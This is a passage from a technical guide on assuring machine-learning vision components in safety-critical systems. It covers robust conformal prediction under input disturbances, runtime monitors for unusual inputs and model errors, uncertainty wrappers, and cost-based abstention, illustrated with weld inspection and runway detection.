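With 99 calibration images and *α* = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The method then guarantees coverage of at least 90%:

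Pr( true label is in the set ) ≥ 1 − *α*

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new example's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It takes one of the lowest 90 places with probability 90%, and in those cases the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces larger sets.

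Lower target miss rates need more calibration data, because *n* examples can't support a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1). A target of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes at least 999 examples. With fewer, the prediction set must include every label to meet the target.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. Because defects are so rare, a component that always returned the set {OK} for Renault's welds would meet a 95% target while missing every defect. Engineers can avoid this by using only defective welds to set the threshold for the KO label. A 99% guarantee for defects then requires at least 99 defective welds, which the competition's dataset could supply.

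Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another. For a 90% target and 200 calibration images, the coverage of the finished component has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a team could easily end up with 87% by chance.

Disturbance in operation breaks the assumption of exchangeability, because the calibration images were clean and the new ones are not. The true labels' scores tend to rise, so more of them exceed *q*. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that coverage quickly fell from its 90% target to nearly zero, even for very small disturbances. Coverage fell more slowly when the component averaged over noisy copies of the input, even without a certificate. Ordinary blur would do less harm than an attack of the same size, because it isn't chosen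 to push the true label out of the set.

### Turning a certificate into a larger set

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by accounting for the score the image might have had without the disturbance. Let *x̃* be the disturbed image that the component receives and *x* the clean image, which it does not have access to. For each label, the component computes a lower bound on the score over all images within *ε* of *x̃*, and includes the label if this bound is at most *q*.

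The clean image is one of those images, so the bound for the true label is no higher than that label's clean score. If the ordinary set for *x* contains the true label, the robust set for *x̃* therefore contains it too. Coverage stays at 1 − *α* or higher for every disturbance up to *ε*.

If the score has Lipschitz constant *L*, the lower bound is *s*(*x̃*, *y*) − *Lε*. As an invented example, suppose the threshold for a weld is *q* = 0.62, with *L* = 1 and *ε* = 0.1.

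| Label | Score | In the ordinary set? | Lower bound | In the robust set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK | 0.40 | Yes | 0.30 | Yes |
| KO | 0.68 | No | 0.58 | Yes |
| UNKNOWN | 0.90 | No | 0.80 | No |

The ordinary set contains only OK, so the operator would skip this weld. The robust set contains both OK and KO, because a disturbance within the limit might have raised the score for KO above the threshold. The component cannot rule out a defect, so it should output UNKNOWN and let the operator inspect the weld. The score for KO exceeds the threshold by 0.06, so the component would still have output OK if the engineers had needed to cover only disturbances smaller than that.

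Subtracting 0.1 from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.72. If all inputs share one Lipschitz constant, a robust set is therefore an ordinary conformal set with a higher coverage target. As a result, even on clean images, robust sets are larger than ordinary sets and contain the correct label more often than the guaranteed rate.

The same reasoning applies when the model predicts a number. For a helicopter weight estimator, the score could be the size of the error. The ordinary interval is then the estimate ± *q*, and the robust interval is the estimate ± (*q* + *Lε*). If the ordinary margin were 40 kg and the tolerated sensor errors could shift the estimate by at most 15 kg, the robust margin would be 55 kg.

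### Smoothing, verification and Lipschitz bounds compared

Most robust conformal methods derive their bounds from randomized smoothing. Gendler and colleagues introduced the first, RSCP, in 2022. It averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the image but treats the estimated average as exact, so the guarantee holds only as the number of copies approaches infinity. A corrected version, RSCP+, adds a margin for sampling error. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that this correction alone made the prediction sets include every label, and that the developers of RSCP+ had to change the score and the training to make the sets smaller.

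CAS, from 2024, uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores, which gives tighter bounds than using their average. But on CIFAR-10, its prediction sets grow considerably if the component uses fewer than about 2,000 noisy copies per image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's BinCP records only whether each noisy copy's score passes a threshold. These yes-or-no results need a smaller margin for sampling error, so about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10. BinCP also computes only one certificate, while CAS needs at least one for each calibration or test image.

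*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes a later method, RCP1, which adds noise once to every calibration image and once to the new image, leaving them exchangeable. The smoothing formula limits how far a disturbance to an image can lower the chance that its noisy copy produces a set containing the true label. The formula is convex (its curve bends upwards), so the average of its results over easy and difficult images is at least as high as its result for their average chance.

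As a result, engineers only have to raise the coverage target until the worst case is acceptable. To keep 90% coverage under disturbances of size 0.25 with *σ* = 0.5, they calibrate for Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or 96.3%. RCP1 takes under 3 minutes to process 5,000 ImageNet images with a large network, while BinCP with 128 copies takes almost 6 hours.

RCP1's speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Under the other methods, if the set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the set for the disturbed one, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. RCP1 guarantees this only on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee. The component may also return different sets for the same image on different runs. Engineers who use it in a critical system should log the noise, because they can't reproduce a failure without it.

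Two methods do not use noise. VRCP gets its bounds from formal verification. One version runs the solver on each new input, and the other runs it only on the calibration data, so it adds no computation during operation. lip-rcp, developed by Massena and colleagues, uses the Lipschitz subtraction from the worked example.

| Method | Source of the bound | Network runs per image | Average set size or other result, for a 90% target |
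|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | Smoothing | Up to about 10,000 | Guarantee ignores sampling error |
| RSCP+ | Smoothing | Up to about 10,000 | Every label, until its developers changed the score |
| CAS | Smoothing | About 2,000 or more | All 1,000 labels on ImageNet |
| BinCP | Smoothing | About 150 | CIFAR-10: 3.8 of 10 labels at distance 0.25 |
| RCP1 | Smoothing | 1 | CIFAR-10: 3.7 labels at 0.25; ImageNet: 34 at 0.25 |
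| VRCP | Verification | 1, plus the solver | Twice the size of BinCP's sets at 0.02; not feasible on ImageNet |
| lip-rcp | Lipschitz constant | 1 | CIFAR-10: 1.7 labels at 0.03; ImageNet: 111 at 0.02 |

The set sizes in the table cannot be used to rank the methods because the distances differ. Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with CAS on ImageNet at a distance of 0.02. CAS took 7.9 seconds per image and always returned all 1,000 labels, while lip-rcp took 0.012 seconds and returned 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage on clean images. The setup put CAS at a disadvantage because it used an ordinarily trained network and only 1,024 noisy copies of each image. But the setup does not fully explain the poor result, since Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also got useless sets from CAS at this target with a network trained on noisy images and 2,000 copies.

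Some smoothing methods can handle ImageNet. RCP1 averaged 14 labels per set there at a distance of 0.06, while lip-rcp averaged eight times as many at three times that distance. Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than lip-rcp and VRCP on CIFAR-10 at small distances, though they used a far larger network. These are comparisons of whole systems, so a method with a looser bound can still produce smaller sets if its network is better.

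RCP1 can return prediction sets too large to be useful when calibration data is scarce. At a distance of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, it returned all ten labels for every image, while BinCP with 150 copies averaged about 5.9 labels. This happened because covering that distance with *σ* = 0.5 requires calibrating for 99.7% coverage, which takes about 370 calibration images, and the experiment used about 205. An engineer who sees a robust method return every label should check the size of the calibration set before concluding that the network is at fault.

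The choice of method depends mainly on what a team can change. If it can train its own network and has to run it on limited hardware, lip-rcp is attractive because its guarantee involves no randomness and its check is only a subtraction. RCP1 suits an existing network when there is time for just one run per image. BinCP's 150 runs are justified when each image needs protection and speed matters less. VRCP is practical only for small networks.

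### Auditing ordinary sets

Robust sets make the component abstain more often even on clean images. Massena and colleagues therefore offer the alternative of keeping the ordinary sets and calculating how much coverage a disturbance could remove. They compute an upper bound, *s* + *Lε*, on the true label's score for each image in a separate labelled evaluation set. If this bound is at most *q*, no disturbance up to *ε* can push the true label out of the set. The share of images that pass, less a margin for sampling error, is a lower bound on coverage under attack.

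In the worked example, suppose the weld is in fact sound. Its true label, OK, has a score of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.62, so the label stays in the set under any disturbance up to 0.22. The audit finds this distance for every evaluation image, which yields a whole curve of guaranteed coverage against size of disturbance. With a chosen probability, the curve is valid at all sizes at once, so an assessor can look up the largest disturbance at which coverage still meets the failure budget. On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues used 5,000 evaluation images and allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the curve was wrong. (Their appendix proves the bound with an extra allowance of 1/*m* for *m* evaluation images, which the main theorem leaves out. With 5,000 images this is only 0.02 percentage points.)

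Lipschitz networks gave a less pessimistic lower bound than formal verification, which was too slow to use on the larger datasets. Engineers can use an audit to find out whether the small, ordinary sets are good enough or whether they need robust ones, but the audit doesn't make the component any safer.

The earlier papers that introduced RSCP and CAS offered similar guarantees for ordinary sets under attack, but Massena and colleagues found the same mistake in both. Each paper estimated worst-case coverage from the same calibration images it used to set the threshold. That estimate depends on the calibration set, but the proof used a lemma that holds only for a number fixed in advance. True coverage can therefore be lower than the stated bound. The mistake does not affect the argument for robust sets in the same papers. Assessors can guard against it by checking that nobody used the evaluation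 images for training or calibration.

### Calibrating on disturbed data

Robust sets and audits both need a bound on the score, which engineers do not have for fog or strong blur. A simpler approach is to disturb the calibration images too. If the images in operation have the same kind and strength of disturbance, the two groups are exchangeable again and the ordinary guarantee applies. However, nobody knows the strength in advance.

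Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, varied the attack strength separately in training, calibration and testing, with a target of 90% coverage. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for transformer networks calibrated on images attacked at a strength of 8/255, which means that the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels.

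| Attack strength in training | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Average set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

The first two rows follow the paper's theory, which predicts that coverage falls steadily as the test attack gets stronger and is near the target when the test and calibration attacks are equally strong. For the ordinarily trained network, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 shifted this range to 13/255 to 18/255 without widening it. Adversarial training greatly reduced the set size. The ordinary network kept its coverage only by returning about eight of the ten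 labels, which is nearly useless.

The results in the last two rows contradict the theory. The networks in those rows had the smallest sets, but their coverage fell to about 70% under attacks weaker than the one used in calibration. A team that calibrated on the worst disturbance it expected, thinking this was cautious, would have lost coverage on nearly clean images.

The attack is the most likely cause of the small sets. Qian and Xing trained and tested their networks with the same fast, single-step attack, which is computed from the correct label. Sets that average 1.1 labels with 90% coverage imply that the network is right about 90% of the time under attack, but the National Academies committee found that the best robust networks had not got much beyond 70%. Qian and Xing's networks had probably learned to recognise traces that this attack leaves in the image. If so, a stronger attack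 would also lower their coverage, and the small sets are not evidence of robustness.

Calibrating on disturbed data is still the most practical option for blur, fog and sensor noise. Engineers can compute a separate threshold for each disturbance level or use one for all levels, and then measure coverage at every level, including zero. They can't assume that a threshold set at the strongest level also maintains coverage at weaker ones.

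### Average coverage and usable sets

Robust methods maintain average coverage under a disturbance of limited size, but coverage still varies between images and can be poor on blurred ones even when the average is high. As with failure rates, engineers have to report coverage separately for each condition in the operating domain.

Average set size can be equally misleading. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare a method that returns one label for half of the images and every label for the rest with a method that always returns 100 of 1,000 labels. The first has the larger average but is far more useful, because half of its answers are definite. On ImageNet, at a distance of 0.25, RCP1 returned 34 labels on average and a single label for only 8.2% of images. A component that abstained whenever the set held more than one label would hand over about 92% of its decisions.

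Many perception components label parts of an image rather than the whole. A system that marks vehicle pixels, for example, needs a limit on the share of them it misses. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended RCP1 to provide such a limit and tested it on street scenes, with a permitted miss rate of 15% and disturbances up to 0.06. Cars filled 5.4% of the average image. The ordinary method marked 8.3% as possibly car, and the robust method marked 11.0%. Pedestrians filled 1.6%, but the ordinary method marked 18.9% and the robust method 25.2%. A vehicle that used the robust method and avoided every area marked as possibly pedestrian would lose a quarter of its view. The experiment used 300 images and a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

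For Renault's component, the engineers need the share of welds that still get a single label at each blur level and the share of defective welds among those labelled OK. An average set size would be of little use because the component has only three labels.

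## Building the runtime monitors

A component that outputs UNKNOWN whenever its prediction set contains two labels already has a simple monitor. That monitor works only while the incoming images resemble the calibration images, so a critical system also needs monitors that check whether they do.

Dario and colleagues distinguish the three types of monitor introduced earlier (ODD, OOD and OMS) by the data each one reads. An ODD monitor checks rules, often using other sensors. An OOD monitor reads the model's input but nothing the model computes from it. An OMS monitor reads the model's internal values or its output. By this definition, many published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors. When one of these detectors raises an alarm, engineers can't tell whether the image was unusual or the model made an error on an ordinary one.

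### Inputs outside the operating domain

In Dario and colleagues' runway-detection system, described earlier, the ODD monitor takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors. It compares six values with the limits for a normal landing and rejects the image if any value is outside them. Engineers can verify such a rule completely, but it covers only what the sensors measure. The operating domain also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset did not record the weather.

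In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe rules for monitoring brightness and blur in images of Renault's welds. They altered images in steps and set the limits where the classifier's performance dropped sharply. The French testing laboratory LNE then evaluated the rules on 11,000 images, counting an alarm as justified if the disturbance to the image was medium or strong.

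| Disturbance | Disturbed images detected | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% |
| Too dark | 99% | 79% |
| Too bright | 100% | 75% |

The rules missed few disturbed images, but between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. LNE compared the alarms with the disturbance, not with the classifier's mistakes, so these figures do not measure how many defects get past the monitor. A monitor could score 100% on this test and still accept every defective weld that the classifier mislabels in good light.

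### Unusual inputs inside the domain

The OOD monitor in the runway system computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and edge content. Before deployment, the engineers compute the same properties for all training images, fit a curve to the distribution of each, and mark the extreme ranges, for example the outermost 1% of values. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is in an extreme range.

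This method suits covariate shifts such as fog, which change an image's overall appearance. It is less suited to semantic shifts, such as an oily rag across the seam, because the image may still have ordinary brightness and plenty of edges. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct training images, has a better chance of detecting the rag. It reconstructs familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, so the monitor can use the reconstruction error as its score. However, engineers have to test this monitor too, because it is itself a learned model.

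### Inputs that look ordinary but make the model fail

OMS monitors look for signs of failure in the model itself. One common method measures distance in feature space. Engineers run the training images through the network, record the values *z* of a late layer, and compute the mean *μ*_c for each class *c* and the covariance Σ, which describes how the features normally vary. The score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

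score = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

With a single feature, the score is the number of standard deviations from the mean, squared. A value 3 units from the mean scores 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.09 if it is 10. The monitor rejects inputs whose score is above a threshold.

Box abstraction, which the two-level guarantee described earlier also relies on, replaces the distance with a yes-or-no test. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) take the training images that the network classifies correctly, group similar ones within each class, and store the lowest and highest value of every monitored neuron for each group. Each group's limits form a box, and the monitor accepts a label only if a new image's values fall inside one of that label's boxes.

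In a two-neuron example, the training images of one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The monitor would accept that label for an input with values (0.03, 0.35) and reject it for (0.20, 0.35). Checking an input took less than a millisecond on a laptop, even with several layers monitored. Engineers can enlarge these ranges, called boxes, to reduce false alarms, but larger boxes also let more unfamiliar inputs through. In one test on handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms.

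The monitors that need the least computation use only the network's output. The best-known one rejects a label if its probability is below a threshold. Henzinger and colleagues show why this can fail. After training on three classes of clothing, their network tended to give images of a fourth class the same extreme probabilities as images of the first three, so the threshold had to be very high. An alternative, the energy score, keeps information about the size of the network's raw scores that the probabilities lose. It is the logarithm of Σₖ e^(*s*ₖ), where *s*ₖ is the raw score for class *k*. For example, raw scores of (10, 5) and (2, −3) both give the first class a probability of 99.3%, but their energy scores are about 10 and 2.

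*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the content of the network's features rather than how typical they are. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance calls for monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", the model's internal picture of the scene. The proposed monitor first needs a list of the meaningful features that the network's final stage uses. If those features are absent for a new image, the monitor discards the prediction, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence.

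### Why detecting unusual inputs is not enough

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge every monitor by how well it catches the model's errors. One reason is that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. When they brightened test images by a factor of 2, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all those images as OOD would discard four correct answers for every error it caught. The other reason is that models also make mistakes on in-distribution inputs, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition.

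To measure the second problem, they simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known origin of each image. They paired each of three ordinary datasets with nine kinds of unusual data and tested two networks, giving 54 cases. The model is always wrong about images of unknown classes, so these should suit such a detector best, but in most of those cases it still missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

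The share of a model's errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses depends on how common unusual inputs are. Suppose a model errs on 7% of ordinary images and on every image of an unknown class. In a test with equal numbers of each, a perfect OOD detector catches about 93% of the errors. If only 1% of images in service belong to unknown classes, the same detector catches about 13%, because most errors occur on ordinary images.

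Guérin and colleagues also found that six monitors ranked differently when tested on detecting OOD data than when tested on catching the model's errors. Box abstraction clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD data. Their argument is about how to evaluate monitors, and most existing detectors can be used unchanged. However, they recommend fitting the monitor only to training images that the model classifies correctly. For box monitors, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

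### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on runway detection: the landing-limit check, a check on the four image properties, and a box monitor on the object detector's last layer. They trained the detector, a small model called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Splitting the data by runway kept near-identical images from appearing in both sets. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, some of them outside the operating domain.

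An output counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or located it poorly. The first three columns below show what Dario and colleagues call safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, each as a share of all test images. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among rejected images |
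|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three types of monitor caught nearly half of the errors. Their combined gain was close to the sum of their individual gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the types complement one another.

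The last column suggests a more cautious reading, because the ODD and OOD monitors did little better than random rejection. If images were rejected at random, 20% of them would be errors, and the share for these two monitors was barely higher. Only the OMS monitor selected errors much better than chance. The gains from independent random monitors would also nearly add up. Among the outputs that all three monitors accepted, 18% were still wrong, compared with 20% without any monitor. The ODD monitor is still useful because operators have no evidence for relying on the system outside its domain, even when its outputs there are correct.

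The second experiment better supports the claim that the monitors complement each other. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels. The ODD monitor could not detect the corruptions because they did not change the recorded position and attitude. The table shows selected results, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Model errs | OOD monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected | OMS monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected |
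|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weak | 28.1% | 23.8% / 57.2% | 6.6% / 8.5% |
| Fog, weak | 24.2% | 8.9% / 31.1% | 5.0% / 7.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Defocus blur, strong | 61.6% | 61.6% / 38.4% | 13.0% / 15.4% |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under strong defocus blur and noise, but only by rejecting every image. Under strong fog it rejected 95% of images, although the model was right on 71% of them. It also missed most of the errors under medium frosted blur.

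The OMS monitor did badly under noise. At the strongest noise level, the model was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all images. This is probably because the monitor checks the features of each runway the model detects, so it has no features to check when noise hides the runway and the model detects nothing.

Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the monitors in series, with ODD first, then OOD, then OMS. The first two do not need the model to run, and they remove the corrupted images that the OMS monitor handles badly. But the researchers conclude that these monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. A disturbance sweep could show how dense fog must be before the model starts to fail. Engineers could then set the OOD limits at that density, as Kaakai and Raffi did with the failure point for welds, rather than where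 training images become rare.

### Setting the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, so engineers must choose a threshold for rejecting an output. The AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's quality, averages performance over all possible thresholds. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but does not identify it.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how the data used to set a monitor's threshold affects the results. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold in four ways: on ordinary images alone, and on ordinary images plus examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine. They always evaluated the monitor on separate images.

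Tuning on ordinary images plus examples of the threat used in the test produced the best thresholds. No method without those examples did as well. Many published evaluations tune and test on different parts of the same set of anomalies, so they overstate how well a monitor will handle an unforeseen threat. The motor-control engineers described earlier had a similar advantage when they tuned a separate threshold for each disturbance.

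Adding a broad mixture of other threats did not solve the problem. The mixture contained both unusual images that the model classified correctly and barely altered ones that it got wrong, so the two groups' scores overlapped more. If engineers do not know which threats to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary images alone and maximising the g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted)

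In 116 of 864 trials, F1, a more common measure, led to a threshold that rejected every test image. Unlike the g-mean, F1 is sensitive to the proportion of errors in the tuning data.

For a critical system, the failure budget should take priority over either measure. The g-mean gives about the same weight to a lost percentage point of safety as to one of availability, but for Renault a missed defect is far worse than an extra inspection. Engineers can choose the threshold that accepts the most correct outputs while keeping missed errors within the budget, then check on fresh data that the monitor stays within it. If the monitor may miss at most 0.8% of errors, as in the earlier example, it must catch all of about 375 errors to confirm this with 95% confidence.

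### Monitors that tolerate small disturbances

A monitor can also raise false alarms because of tiny changes in lighting. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, prevents some of these by accounting for disturbances when building the monitor. An ordinary box monitor records one value per neuron for each training image. Cheng's version instead calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every disturbance changing each input value by at most Δ, and stretches the box to include both bounds. It calculates them with the same kind of solver used to formally verify networks.

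The method also works for monitors that record only which neurons are on or off. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) introduced such a monitor. It stores the patterns seen in correctly classified training images and patterns that differ from them in only a few neurons. In Cheng's version, if a disturbance could leave a neuron either on or off, the monitor accepts both states.

This guarantees that no input within Δ of a training image will trigger an alarm. Cheng tested the monitor on a network that steered a vehicle around a laboratory track. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, and the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before. Some other monitors in the study raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind.

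The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit missed errors. If an attacker changes a training image by less than Δ and the network mislabels it, the guarantee could force the monitor to accept the result. Engineers should therefore set Δ no higher than the largest disturbance to which they have shown the network to be robust.

### Certified margins and uncertainty wrappers

The monitor can use a robustness certificate as its signal. With the Lipschitz networks described earlier, it can reject every output whose top score exceeds the second-highest by 2*ε* or less, where *ε* is the size of the disturbance that the component must tolerate. Tramèr's theorem limits how much protection a detector could add if it reads only the same image. A certified label can still be wrong, so the component also needs an estimate of its error rate.

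Uncertainty wrappers, from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, estimate the error rate from outside the model. They build on a division of uncertainty into three sources, which *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (2018) describes as layers: the model's inherent limitations, the quality of the input, and use outside the intended scope. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how a wrapper works:

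1. Engineers list factors that could reduce input quality, such as rain or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one, such as a rain sensor.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to divide the inputs into groups with similar error rates.
3. Engineers count the model's errors in each group on separate, representative calibration data, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level.
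4. A scope check estimates how likely the current input is to be outside the intended conditions, for example from the vehicle's location.
5. The wrapper combines the two estimates.

Suppose the model made 10 errors on 1,000 calibration images in light rain, an observed error rate of 1% with a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%. If the input has a 2% chance of being out of scope and engineers count every out-of-scope output as wrong, the combined estimate is 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.017), or about 3.7%. The monitor can compare this figure with the failure budget.

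Domain experts can read the tree and challenge it, which they cannot do with a network's own confidence. Its main weakness is that the wrapper uses only the listed factors, so an oily rag on a seam would not raise the estimate unless someone had listed it. The tree's estimates can also jump abruptly, so a pedestrian at 15.1 metres may get a very different estimate from one at 14.9 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian detection. All five reduced the jumps but were slower and harder to interpret. Random forests, which average many trees, had the most promising accuracy.

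### Monitoring over time

Some problems become visible only over many inputs. Correct labels are rarely available during operation, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, point out, so engineers often use changes in the data as a substitute for measuring accuracy. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* describes SafeML, a method that compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. One of the distances it can use, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

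*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_training(*x*) − *F*_recent(*x*)|

where *F*(*x*) is the share of values no greater than *x*. If 20% of training images but 65% of recent ones have a brightness below 80, *D* is at least 0.45. The original SafeML raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a fixed threshold.

In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) convert the distance into an estimated error rate. They make calibration batches with different proportions of corrupted images, measure each batch's distance and error rate, and fit a curve to the results. An uncertainty wrapper can use the estimate for its scope check. In their traffic-sign experiment, they used batches of 50 images and computed the distances from the classifier's internal features because raw pixels separated the data less well.

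The method was calibrated on images with fog and frost. On new images with the same corruptions, one version rejected nine batches, three of them wrongly, and missed two bad ones. On images with unfamiliar blur, it rejected 15, seven wrongly, and missed none. These results imply only eight bad batches in each test, too few for a reliable error rate. The published table is also inconsistent, because the results for different distances on the same data imply different numbers of bad batches.

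Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* reports estimated error rates between 0.88 and 1.00 for ten batches of house-number photographs given to a traffic-sign model, compared with at most 0.11 for traffic signs. For a person detector designed for everyday photographs, the estimates on street scenes from another dataset were only 0.43 to 0.47, so a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted every batch.

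Batch monitors suit gradual changes such as worsening vibration, but one strange weld among 50 hardly changes the distance. When a system receives several images of the same object, it can combine their labels, as *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) does for successive images of a traffic sign. Suppose the error estimates for three images are 5%, 10% and 20%. Multiplying them gives 0.1%, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Taking the lowest gives 5% but favours overconfident estimates, and taking the highest gives 20%, which may be too cautious to be useful.

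Their wrapper instead learns the error rate from the sign's history. It uses the number of images, how many of their labels match the combined label, how many different labels have appeared, and the total certainty of the matching labels. Combining the labels improved accuracy, and adding these factors improved the uncertainty estimates.

Kaakai and Raffi propose combining monitors over three time scales. A present-time monitor checks each input or output against its limits. A near-past monitor looks for patterns over a recent period, such as an output that keeps oscillating. A near-future monitor extends the current trend to predict when it will cross a limit. For example, if weld photographs are getting steadily darker, staff could replace a failing lamp before the brightness reaches its lower limit.

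They reason that well-designed systems can tolerate a single wrong output, while persistent errors are more likely to coincide with another fault. This is reasonable for an aircraft that takes many images during an approach, but not for Renault's component, where one wrong label can let a defective weld through. There, the per-image monitors have to meet the failure budget on their own. Kaakai and Raffi report results only for the present-time monitor because they were still developing the other two.

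## From uncertainty and alarms to action

An error estimate or an alarm improves safety only if it changes what the system does next. Renault's weld component handles one photograph at a time, so it can withhold its label and leave the weld to the operator. If a network that steers an aircraft withholds its output, something else has to take over the steering in time, because the aircraft keeps moving.

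### What each label costs

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer. Engineers measure its performance by the share of outputs the system accepts and the error rate among those outputs. A stricter threshold for accepting outputs usually lowers both, so before choosing a threshold, engineers need to know how harmful it is to accept a wrong output and to reject a correct one.

The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives these costs for Renault's welds, without naming a unit:

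| True state | Labelled KO | Labelled OK | Labelled UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Sound | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability that a weld is defective, the expected cost of each label is:

cost(OK) = 0.4(1 − *p*) + 3000*p* = 0.4 + 2999.6*p*

cost(UNKNOWN) = 20(1 − *p*) + 41*p* = 20 + 21*p*

cost(KO) = 30(1 − *p*) + 26.4*p* = 30 − 3.6*p*

The label with the lowest expected cost is OK when *p*, the probability that the weld is defective, is below about 0.66%, UNKNOWN from there to about 40.7%, and KO above that. The lower threshold is so low because passing a defective weld costs 2,959 more than referring it to the operator, which is about 151 times the extra cost of referring a sound weld instead of passing it (19.6).

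About 1.4% of Renault's welds are defective, so the average weld's probability of being defective is above the lower threshold. The component should output OK only when the photograph shows that a weld is less than half as likely as average to be defective. The blurred weld in the first example had a 3% chance of being defective. Labelling it OK has an expected cost of 90.4, compared with 20.6 for UNKNOWN, so the operator should have inspected it.

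Minimising the average cost does not guarantee that the component stays within its failure budget. The rule accepts welds with a defect probability of up to 1 in 152. If that lets through more defects than Renault can tolerate, the engineers have to lower the threshold.

### How a disturbance changes the decision

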